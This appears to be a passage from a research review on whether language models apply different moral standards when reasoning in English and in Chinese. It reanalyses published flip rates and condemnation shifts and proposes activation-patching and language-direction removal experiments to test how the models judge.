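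Averaged over the nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the rate by 7.16 points on the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 3.46 points for the input language. On the Chinese set, the shifts were 6.88 and 3.34 points, respectively.

These averages deserve some caution because they don't match the rates the paper lists for each model. The listed rates give 11.3 points for the reasoning language against 7.2 on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 against 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Some of the listed rates are probably wrong. According to Grok's, changing the reasoning language moved its condemnation rate by over 19 points on the Reddit set, but the paper also reports that this change flipped only 12.0% of its verdicts. On a fixed set of cases, a rate can't move by more than the share of verdicts that flip. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations, but "twice as large"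 is only approximate.

The result doesn't depend on the original translations. When Li, Kang and De Bie repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate, the averages for eight models were 7.79 and 3.35 points. Ernie accounts for much of that gap, and without it the averages fall to 4.9 and 2.9.

### Equal numbers of flips, unequal shifts

A flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when one condition changes. It gives quite a different impression of the same experiment:

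| Average over nine models | Reddit: reasoning language changed | Reddit: input language changed | Chinese set: reasoning language changed | Chinese set: input language changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in condemnation rate, in points | 7.16 | 3.46 | 6.88 | 3.34 |
| Verdicts that flipped | 17.8% | 18.3% | 13.1% | 16.1% |

Changing the input language flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language on the Reddit dilemmas, and more on the Chinese set. Four models (Claude, Grok, GLM and GPT-OSS) were clearly more sensitive to the input language on the Chinese set, while the other five were about equally sensitive to input and reasoning language on both sets.

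The two measures differ because opposite flips cancel out in the condemnation rate. Across eight models and 13,017 pairs of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, switching from English to Chinese reasoning flipped 2,518 verdicts, 1,710 from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 808 the other way. The difference of 902 is 6.9% of all pairs, close to the reported shift. Changing the input language flipped about as many verdicts, but in the average model roughly 11% moved in one direction and 7% in the other, so most of the flips cancelled out.

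The twofold effect is therefore a net shift in strictness. The paper's abstract says the reasoning language contributes "roughly twice the variance", which a reader could easily take to mean twice as many changed verdicts. For a parent asking one question about one diary, the flip rate is more relevant, and it gives no reason to worry less about the language of the question.

Changing both languages at once flipped 22.3% of the Reddit verdicts, not much more than changing either one alone, because many of the same dilemmas flip under each change.

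### Stricter, or guided by different values?

A model could condemn fewer people in Chinese for two reasons. It could weigh moral considerations the same way but have a higher threshold for calling an act wrong, which is a shift in strictness. Or it could weigh those considerations differently, for instance by putting loyalty above fairness, which is a shift in priorities. Only a shift in priorities would mean that the model has different moral values in each language.

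Li, Kang and De Bie separate the two with the formula introduced earlier, in which the log-odds of "wrong" are a general severity β₀ plus a weighted sum of seven considerations. These include care, loyalty, authority in the family and authority in society. Five language models scored each story on each consideration, from −2 if the story's author acts against it to +2 if it is the author's main principle.

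Nearly all the change in Ernie's verdicts came from strictness (β₀), which fell from +0.218 to −0.729 when its reasoning on English Reddit stories switched from English to Chinese. For a story that scores zero on every consideration, this drop lowers the probability of a "wrong" verdict from 55% to 33%. The weight on care, by far Ernie's largest, barely changed (−0.759 and −0.753). Across models on the Reddit set, β₀ was about twice as sensitive to the reasoning language as to the input language, while several weights responded more to the input language.

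The order of the weights was also fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. With only seven considerations, that is about the correlation that results when three neighbouring pairs swap places. The main priorities stay the same when the language changes, but some of the lesser ones may change order.

Li, Kang and De Bie conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. But they also say that the reasoning language activates different moral frameworks, and leniency alone does not easily explain their example. A woman learns from her husband that her brother has a secret daughter, and tells their parents. In English, the model counted loyalty against her and condemned her for violating her brother's privacy. In Chinese, it counted loyalty in her favor and excused her because she had acted out of concern for family truth and responsibility.

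Such cases can occur even when the average weights are stable, because the formula summarises hundreds of verdicts and can miss a few reversals. This case shows that a reversal can come with a different moral argument, but the researchers picked it for its large shift, so it does not show how often that happens. Both the story and the reasoning changed language, so it is also unclear which change caused the reversal.

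They also compare the results with bilingual people, whose moral judgments can shift in a foreign language. The comparison fits Ernie poorly, because if reasoning in a foreign language made models more lenient, we would expect a model from a Chinese company to be more lenient in English. Ernie was much harsher in English.

### Did the language do it, or the instruction?

Besides changing the language, the instruction told the model to be a native speaker. A model playing a Chinese person might judge by standards it associates with Chinese people, whatever language it reasons in.

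Nearly all the models reasoned in Chinese when told to, but some often failed to reason in English about Chinese stories. Ernie never reasoned in English about them, yet it condemned 43.6% of authors under the English instruction and 31.5% under the Chinese one, according to the listed rates. English reasoning therefore can't explain the 12-point difference. The persona, or some other effect of the instruction, must have changed the verdicts.

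Li, Kang and De Bie reply that the pattern holds in the six models that followed the instruction at least 94% of the time. In those models, the reasoning language changed the condemnation rate by 5.17 points and the input language changed it by 3.54, a ratio of 1.46. In the other three models, the ratio was 3.42. The lower ratio is the better estimate of the reasoning language's effect, though the persona also changed with the language in those six models.

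To test the persona more directly, they instructed three models to answer 30 stories in Chinese but keep exactly the ethical principles they would use in English. Compared with verdicts from a standard English prompt, the flip rate fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen, and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. They read the remaining flips as a sign that the effect is more than role-play. But the reductions for Qwen and Claude appear to be only one story each, and a model may be unable to follow such an instruction, since it would have to predict its own English verdicts.

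A different experiment avoids the native-speaker persona. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 advise a fictional nuclear power in a strategy game. The country was already winning, and its opponent couldn't retaliate. Touchent crossed English and Japanese prompts with an instruction to write all analysis in English or Japanese, and ran each combination 30 times:

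| Language of the prompt | Launched when told to reason in English | Launched when told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The reasoning language again had the larger effect, this time on the model's own decision rather than its verdict about someone else. With the English prompt, Claude launched in 40% of runs when given no instruction about reasoning and in 93% when told to reason in English. An instruction about language can change a decision even when the language stays the same, perhaps by making the model analyse the game more deliberately. Touchent gave all four groups the same kind of instruction, so the comparison between English and Japanese reasoning is still sound, but it covers only one model in one scenario.

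### Shorter reasoning and single runs

Chinese reasoning in the experiment by Li, Kang and De Bie was also about a quarter as long as English reasoning, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations. The models may have been lenient because they deliberated less. Part of the difference in length comes from the writing system, since the researchers counted characters, and the five-letter word "diary" is only two characters in Chinese (日记). They acknowledge the problem and recommend comparing texts of matched length, but did not do so themselves.

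Evidence from English suggests that the amount of reasoning has little effect on moral verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five leading models on 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning at its lowest setting and at a higher one. Between 1% and 9% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Shorter reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain flip rates near 18%. The comparison is loose, however, because all five models already agreed on 79 of the scenarios, and Claude used an average of only 33 reasoning tokens.

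Another weakness is that Li, Kang and De Bie ran each condition only once. They set the randomness to zero, but that doesn't guarantee identical answers. Madur found that verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios varied across three runs, in some cases with the randomness at zero. Madur also notes that Anthropic's extended thinking doesn't allow zero randomness.

Dilemmas from the same Reddit forum give a rough idea of how much verdicts vary between runs. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, three runs gave identical verdicts on 96.1% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and 86.6% for DeepSeek V3. When three verdicts aren't all the same, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs of an unchanged question would differ on at least 2.6% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek. This variation could account for a good part of an 18% flip rate. It is less likely to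 explain the net shift, because random flips should go in both directions about equally.

### When the reasoning texts are alike

If the written reasoning causes the difference, verdicts should rarely flip when a model writes much the same argument in both languages. Li, Kang and De Bie tested this on the 13,017 pairs by scoring how similar the texts were in meaning. Verdicts flipped in 19.34% of all pairs, but in only 2.93% of pairs in the top quarter for similarity of both the reasoning and the final explanation.

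The drop is weaker support than it looks, because most of it comes from the explanations. Among pairs in the top quarter for similarity of reasoning alone, the flip rate was still 14.47%. The model gives its explanation after its verdict, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict. Two explanations of "wrong" will resemble each other more than an explanation of "wrong" resembles one of "not wrong", so selecting pairs with similar explanations largely selects pairs with the same verdict.

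The reasoning comes before the verdict, and the fall from 19.34% to 14.47% is consistent with the reasoning somewhat affecting the verdict. This evidence could still be partly circular, because a model often states its conclusion near the end of its reasoning.

Li, Kang and De Bie interpret the remaining 2.93% as a sign that the reasoning language also affects the later step of turning reasoning into a verdict. Ordinary variation between runs alone could produce that many flipped verdicts.

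### Explanations that converge more than verdicts

Farid and colleagues compared explanations across more languages. The latest version of their paper, *One Model, Many Morals*, tests 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On dilemmas translated from English, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones 18% of the time and from their Chinese ones 21% of the time. On dilemmas with human judgments collected separately in each language, the models matched people best in English (a score of 0.75 out of 1) and worst in Hindi (0.32).

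The explanations seemed more uniform across languages. Another model scored how strongly each of ten ethical theories influenced the explanations written by Qwen3.5 27B. Utilitarianism had the most influence in five languages, with between 38% and 56% of the total weight, while duty-based ethics had the most in Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language alters a model's judgments much more than it alters the moral abstractions behind them.

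This uniformity broadly agrees with the stable priorities that Li, Kang and De Bie found, but there are reasons to discount it. Several of the prompts told the model which theory to use (one cast it as an expert in utilitarian ethics), so some of the uniformity came from the prompts. The categories are also so broad that two explanations can both be utilitarian and still disagree about whether reading the diary would do more good than harm.

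A 20% difference in verdicts can't be compared with a difference in theories on a common scale. When Madur increased the amount of reasoning, models changed the ethical theory they named on 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than they changed their verdicts. Labels for explanations can evidently be either more or less stable than verdicts. Because Farid and colleagues always used the same language for the prompt and the reasoning, their results can't show whether the prompt language or the reasoning language made the verdicts diverge.

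### Different standards or more mistakes?

A flipped verdict may also be a mistake, and *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of when this is likely. Models had to judge whether an act was acceptable to a character whose values the prompt described. The answer could be yes, no or ambiguous, and the character's values determined which was correct. Native speakers had reviewed the scenarios and adapted them to each culture, for instance by replacing American companies with local ones.

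Without any constraint, Qwen3 4B reasoned in the language of the question only 31% of the time across five languages other than English. A prefilled opening phrase raised this to 92%. Accuracy, measured by a score that weights the three answers equally, fell by 2.17 points on average, from 58.59 to 56.42:

| Language | Score without forcing | Score with forced opening | Reasoning in that language: before | After |
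|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 65.65 | 64.05 | 17% | 88% |
| Hindi | 52.27 | 45.66 | 21% | 99% |
| Korean | 56.68 | 51.24 | 13% | 99% |
| Malay | 62.48 | 63.42 | 16% | 89% |
| Chinese | 55.87 | 57.74 | 87% | 85% |

Most of the loss was in Hindi and Korean. The Chinese score rose slightly, but this is weak evidence about Chinese reasoning because the model already reasoned in Chinese most of the time. With further training and prompts that supplied relevant moral theories, the average with the reasoning language forced rose to 60.61, although Hindi stayed below its original unforced score. That comparison can't isolate the effect of language, since the theories and the training may have helped regardless of the reasoning language.

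Lee and colleagues measured how well a model applies someone else's values, not what it would decide for itself. Still, a model that misapplies stated values more often when it reasons in Hindi will probably also make more mistakes in its own moral reasoning in Hindi. If its verdict on the diary changed when it reasoned in Hindi, the cause could plausibly be a reasoning error rather than a different moral standard. A shift in strictness is easier to believe between English and Chinese, because the larger models are strong in both.

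### Which explanation fits best

Pure versions of A (an English pivot) and B (a language-neutral judgment) predict that changing only the reasoning language should change verdicts little. The net shift towards leniency counts against both, even after allowing for the persona and for single runs. Explanation C, in which the model uses one description of the case across languages but weighs it separately in each, fits better, though the weights changed less than C predicts. The results most resemble what we would expect from a model that describes and weighs a case in much the same way in both languages, then applies a different level of strictness in each.

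That description fits the behaviour, but more than one internal process could produce the same behaviour. For example, a model could compute the weighted sum of considerations once, in a form common to all languages, and add a severity term β₀ that depends on the reasoning language.

A second model has complete, separate judges for English and Chinese. Training gave the two judges the same weights but different values of β₀. This model is a case of explanation D, yet it gives every verdict with exactly the same probability as the first model. Testing more dilemmas, more languages or more repetitions would therefore not distinguish the two models.

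A and B could also both still be true when a model reasons in writing, because the reasoning becomes part of what it judges. In the case of the secret daughter, a model might write "privacy" in English and "family truth" in Chinese. It could then weigh these different grounds with the same internal process and still condemn the woman in one language and excuse her in the other.

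## Experiments that could show whether a verdict is computed once

Researchers have to change a model's judgment in one language and see whether its judgment in another also changes to tell whether the model makes one judgment or separate judgments that happen to agree. The closest completed test of this kind concerns political opinions.

### Training in English and testing in five languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó designed *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* to test whether a model's opinions transfer between languages or whether the model holds separate opinions in each.

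They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that help people find the party closest to their views. A model had to agree or disagree with each one in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Changes to the statements and instructions produced 72 versions of each statement, and the researchers sampled 30 answers to every version, or 516,240 answers per model and language. They scored the model's stance on each of eight issues, such as migration or the environment, as

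stance = (answers in favour − answers against) / all answers

Only six of 15 models answered consistently enough to analyse, and their opinions already differed little between languages. The researchers then trained two of the six, Phi 3.5 (about 3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, on English text alone. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from the manifestos of parties in seven English-speaking countries and showed each statement with the answer options in both orders, which made 20,000 examples. For each example, the training made one answer more likely and the other less likely. To move a model to the right, they trained it to agree with the right-wing statements and disagree with the left-wing ones. Since there were equal numbers of both, the model could not succeed just by agreeing more often.

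The opinions moved in all five languages. They moved further to the right than to the left, because both models had started on the left on most issues. After training, Phi's stances did not differ significantly between languages on any issue, and Llama's differed significantly only on the welfare state, in the version trained to the right. The training also affected the short opinion pieces the models wrote. Those by the left-trained versions leaned furthest left, and those by the right-trained versions leaned left the least.

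This is good evidence that the opinions are not fully separate, but finding no significant difference does not show that there is none. Some issues had as few as 16 statements, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gap. More answers also dropped out in French than in English. The share that clearly agreed or disagreed fell from 98% before training to 87% afterwards in French, but only from 99% to 96% in English. The earlier figures average six models and the later ones four trained versions, so the training may not explain the whole drop. Weeber, Ceron and Padó suggest that the trained models may have answered in English more often. If the missing French answers would have shown a smaller shift, the results make the languages look more alike than they are.

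The choice of languages matters more, because all five are Western European languages with plenty of training text. In Xiang and colleagues' unlearning experiment, training in English affected German far more than Chinese, so the five-language experiment might turn out differently with Chinese, Hindi or Swahili.

A shared answering step could also produce the result. Suppose a model forms its opinions separately in English and German, and a common final step turns each opinion into "agree" or "disagree". Training might change only the final step, making it favour whatever sounds right-wing. The answers would then shift in every language, even though the opinions behind them were still separate. The free-text results make this less likely, but a common step might also influence which arguments the model chooses.

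Repeating the training in Chinese would help distinguish an English pivot (explanation A) from language-neutral judgment (explanation B), because only under A might training in English spread to other languages more than training in Chinese does. But it would not show where in the model the processing of different languages converges, which is why patching is useful.

### A patching test for the diary question

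Nobody appears to have published an experiment that patches moral verdicts from one language into another. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) is the closest work in method, but it is in English only. The study patched 14 models using 227 pairs of phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. It copied the output of one attention head (one of the units that make up a layer's attention) from the better phrase into the worse one and measured how far the model's judgment moved.

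In each model they had picked ten heads with large effects on moral judgments. On new phrases, these heads mattered just as much for judgments of rudeness, imprudence, ugliness and bad reasoning. Their share of the total effect on moral phrases, divided by their share on the other norms, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. A patch that makes a Chinese verdict harsher might therefore carry a general sense that something is bad. To check, researchers could also patch from English runs about rude or careless acts and see whether those patches change the moral verdict as much.

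For the diary question, the experiment could go like this:

1. Write the case in English and Chinese, and end both prompts with the same marker, "Answer:" in Latin letters. The last position then has the same role in both runs. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) uses this marker in every language, including Korean.
2. Ask each question many times and keep the cases on which the model gives a stable verdict. Suppose it says "not wrong" about the frightened parent in both languages.
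3. Run the English prompts that will serve as donors and save the hidden state at the marker in every layer.
4. Run the Chinese prompt about the frightened parent, replace its state at one layer with an English one, and record the probabilities of both verdicts. Repeat this for every layer.
5. Do the same for several hundred cases, choosing the best layer on one half and reporting the results on the other. Liga and colleagues warn that components look more specialised than they are when researchers test them on the cases used to select them.

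Step 4 needs at least four kinds of donor, for much the same reason that Qian and Scherrer needed several in their translation experiments:

| English donor | Verdict in the donor run | What the donor tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same dilemma: the frightened parent | Not wrong | Whether an English state disrupts the Chinese run |
| A different dilemma with the same verdict: a parent reads a postcard left on the table | Not wrong | Whether the state carries anything besides the verdict |
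| A different dilemma with the opposite verdict: a manager takes credit for a colleague's work | Wrong | Whether a verdict can cross between languages |
| An average over many dilemmas, half with each verdict | None | How much of the effect comes from English or the answer format |

If a verdict can carry over from English to Chinese, the manager donor should change the Chinese answer to "wrong" and the other three should not. If the average donor changes it just as often, the cause is either a signal that all the English runs share or disruption of the Chinese run. If the postcard donor lowers the probability of "wrong" more than the same-dilemma donor does, the state carries some measure of how serious the case is as well as a yes or no.

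If the patch from the manager donor succeeds, that would count against explanation D, in which the model judges the case separately in each language. It would not rule out C, in which the model uses one description of the case across languages but weighs it separately in each. Under C, the patch could carry the facts about the manager into the Chinese run, where the model would weigh them as it usually does in Chinese and condemn the manager.

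To distinguish C from A and B, researchers need a donor case that the model judges differently in the two languages. Suppose the model answers "wrong" in English but "not wrong" in Chinese when asked about a teacher who reads a pupil's messages. The researchers copy the English state for the teacher into a Chinese run about an idly curious parent, whose behavior the model also judges wrong in Chinese. Under C, the model then evaluates the facts about the teacher as it normally does in Chinese and answers "not wrong". A copied verdict could not produce that answer, because the donor and target runs both originally gave "wrong".

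| Explanation | English manager state in the Chinese run about the frightened parent | English teacher state in the Chinese run about the curious parent |
|---|---|---|
| A: English pivot | Changes the answer to "wrong" once the Chinese states are English-like | Leaves the answer at "wrong" |
| B: language-neutral judgment | Changes the answer to "wrong" from the middle layers on | Leaves the answer at "wrong" |
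| C: shared description, separate weighing | Changes the answer to "wrong" from the middle layers on | Changes the answer to "not wrong" in the middle layers |
| D: separate judgments | Has no more effect than the average donor, except perhaps in the last layers | Has no consistent effect |

The teacher test needs many such cases, but under A or B they should be rare, because the languages would disagree only by chance or when a conversion lost information. The translations also have to describe the same events. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* shows one way to check this. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed a sample of the translations, and ratings of the moral considerations in each story correlated above 0.8 between the two versions.

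### Turning flips into a transfer index

A flip rate is hard to interpret alone, since some verdicts resist any patch and others change after almost any disturbance. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, dealt with the same problem in a different setting. They studied how a model keeps track of a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, in a dream or in someone's beliefs. They trained a small set of directions to control the answer for one such context, applied the same directions to the others, and calculated

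transfer index = (cross-type flips − random floor) / (within-type flips − random floor)

An index of 0 means the directions worked no better than random ones in the new context, and 1 means they worked as well as in the original.

The same formula suits languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese donors flip 90% of Chinese verdicts, random states flip 10%, and English donors flip 74%. The index is

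(0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80

The result depends heavily on the floor. If the average English donor flipped 40% of verdicts and the researchers used that as the floor, the index would be (0.74 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.68. Tests with random states also need many repetitions, because results can vary widely. In one test by Steele and colleagues, three random directions produced flip rates from 2% to 57%.

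They decided in advance that 0.7 or more would count as a shared mechanism. This is sensible because researchers may be tempted to lower the threshold after seeing a result that falls just short. The averages for their three models were 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71, but single runs went as low as 0.67 in the first model and 0.66 in the third. Researchers should therefore also decide in advance whether the average or every run must reach the threshold.

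Sample size matters for the same reason. With 100 cases in each condition, the invented index of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92, which includes the bar. With 400 cases in each, the interval would be about 0.74 to 0.86.

An index of 0.80 could mean that the languages share all of the judgment on four-fifths of the dilemmas and none on the rest, or that the English states fit slightly badly on every dilemma, so it should not be read as the percentage of the judgment that the languages share. C also predicts a high index on ordinary cases, so the researchers would need to report the disputed cases separately.

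### How a patch can mislead

As in the reading-comprehension experiments, a patch may carry only the letter of the answer. Researchers can test this by swapping the options in one language, so that A means "wrong" in the English prompt and "not wrong" in the Chinese one. After a patch from an English run that answered A, the Chinese run should answer B if the patch carried the verdict and A if it carried only the letter.

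The patch may also make the model say "wrong" without changing what it concludes from the case. Steele and colleagues found a similar split between what a model reports and what it concludes in Qwen2.5 3B. They gave it an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, while red and brown things go to Ben. One set of directions changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. Another set changed the recipient every time but the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The split was less clean in a second model, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time.

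A researcher could patch the diary example at the end of the story, before the question, and then ask either whether the parent was wrong or whether the parent owes the daughter an apology. If only the first answer changes, the patch has probably transferred the word rather than the judgment.

A patch can fail because later layers undo it. Replacing the state at the marker leaves the whole Chinese story in place at earlier positions, so later layers can read the parent's fear again and restore the original verdict. Backup circuits, which take over when another part of the network stops working normally, can also restore it. A failed patch therefore doesn't show that a signal is absent, and Qian and Scherrer add that several layers may share the signal. Patching a few consecutive layers makes the change harder to undo. Patching every later layer would always succeed, but this would prove nothing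 because it copies the donor's final answer.

The patch also puts one English state among Chinese ones, which never happens in normal use. In the last layers, the English state may make "wrong" more likely and "错" less likely, even though both words express the same verdict. *Bridge Routing Heads* reports a similar effect on factual questions, where late activations from one language suppressed the correct answer in another. Researchers should therefore count a verdict in either language and record the language separately.

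Replacing only part of a state can reduce the disruption, but researchers have to choose which part. Steele and colleagues found that a direction calculated by subtraction flipped 58.3% of answers, the same share as a random direction. One direction found by training flipped 88.3%, and four together flipped all of them. However, training may find directions that produce the desired answer without being the ones the model normally uses. Testing them on new cases and against an equal number of random directions helps to detect this.

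Even a clear failure would not prove that the languages use separate mechanisms. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small networks on addition in two invented languages with no words in common, using numbers that wrapped around after 112, like hours on a clock. The networks represented both languages' answers in almost the same few directions, but the states for the same number in the two languages were not similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015.

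Addition alone doesn't determine which numbers in the two languages correspond, so one language can use a rearranged version of the other's code. For example, doubling every number keeps correct sums correct (2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 6 = 10). When the networks also had to learn which of two numbers was larger, the rearrangements no longer worked and the similarity rose to 0.843. A model could likewise judge English and Chinese cases in the same part of the network but encode "wrong" differently in each language, and a direct patch would then fail.

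Researchers could fit a rotation to translate between the two codes, but Zhou and colleagues' rotated patches worked even between models that shared no parts. A patch that succeeds without a rotation is therefore much more informative than one that fails or one that succeeds with a rotation.

Switching components off avoids the problem of matching codes. Liga and colleagues removed their ten heads from models judging scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions. This shrank the gap between the models' judgments of acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37–39%, while removing ten random heads shrank it by 1–3%. A researcher could find the important heads with English cases and then remove them while the model judges in Chinese. If this weakened the Chinese verdicts as much as removing the heads found with Chinese cases, both languages would depend on the same parts. The model might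 still use those parts differently in each language, just as the models in the study used the same heads for both morality and manners.

These experiments work best with one-word answers. When a model writes its reasoning first, the verdict may form over hundreds of tokens, and a patch at the end of the prompt may lose its effect long before the answer. To hold the written reasoning fixed, the researcher can give the Chinese run a translation of reasoning that the model wrote in English, then patch just before the verdict. If the translated reasoning changes the verdict without any patch, that would show the effect of the text. If a patch still changes the verdict when both runs contain the same reasoning, the hidden states must influence the verdict beyond the effect of the text.

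### Removing the language from the hidden states

Another approach is to remove the information about the language and see whether the verdicts converge. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, provides a method. It takes thousands of sentence pairs from United Nations documents and finds, for each layer, the direction d that best separates the two languages among the main directions of variation. If μ is the average of all the states, the intervention is

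h ← h − ((h − μ)·d) d

This sets the position along d to the average for the two languages and leaves everything else unchanged. Because the sentences come from official documents rather than the dilemmas, d is less likely to contain the verdicts.

Suppose the model has one scale of severity with a different cut-off in each language, as in the earlier example, and uses d to set the cut-off. Removing d would make it apply the same cut-off in both languages, so the verdicts on the frightened parent would match. If we removed a random direction instead, the verdicts should still conflict. Under C, removing d should also make the verdicts converge, if later layers use d to decide which language's weights to apply. Under D, we have no reason to expect convergence. The test can therefore show that the language signal causes the disagreement, but we would still need the teacher donor to distinguish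 C from a common scale with two cut-offs.

Srivastav tested seven models with English, Chinese and Spanish. Adding the direction reliably changed the output language. In Qwen 3.5 2B, removing it from the early and middle layers left Chinese answers in Chinese, while removing it from the final layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. The middle layers are a better place for a verdict test than the final layer, because the model still answers in the language of the question.

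The lack of any effect in the middle layers may also mean that the removal was incomplete. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) removed many directions at once from the states of four models reading school maths problems in 11 languages. In three of the models, a probe trained before the removal to identify the language fell to between 24% and 36% accuracy at the layers the paper singled out. But a new probe trained after the removal identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, so the states still contained that information in directions the first probe had not relied on.

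If verdicts still differ after a removal like this, the remaining language information could be the cause. Researchers could keep removing directions until a newly trained probe can no longer identify the language, but each removal may also remove some of the content. They would need to show that the model still judges easy cases normally, for example by excusing the parent who reads a postcard and condemning the one who reads the diary aloud to guests.

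Convergence can be misleading too. The removal that most improved Qwen2.5 7B's maths scores in the study by Punglia and colleagues worked partly by changing the language of the answers:

| Intervention on Qwen2.5 7B | Correct | In the right language | Correct and in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half removed | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, fully removed | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

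Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with English ones produced similar gains in accuracy, but most answers were no longer in the language of the question. Chinese verdicts might also move closer to the English ones only because the model has started working in English. A fair test would count only verdicts given in Chinese and compare the effect of the removal with that of simply asking the model to reason in English.

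The verdicts could also converge because the model has stopped distinguishing between cases, much as the steering by Nadeem and colleagues moved most political answers close to neutral.

So far, the evidence for convergence concerns hidden states, not verdicts. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) grouped emotion words by the similarity of their hidden states. In the middle layers, only 13–27% of translated pairs initially fell into the same group. After the researchers removed language differences from the hidden states, 61–81% did, compared with the 16–21% expected by chance. This shows that language differences can hide a common arrangement of emotions, but the models made no moral judgments in this study.

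The common arrangement may be centered on English. In *When Less Language is More* (2025), removing language directions drew the states for different languages together around the English ones. In a verdict test, researchers should therefore check which verdicts change. If the Chinese verdicts move to match the English ones and the English verdicts stay the same, the model is probably using an English default. If both move and meet in between, the model more likely has a common scale with a different cut-off in each language.
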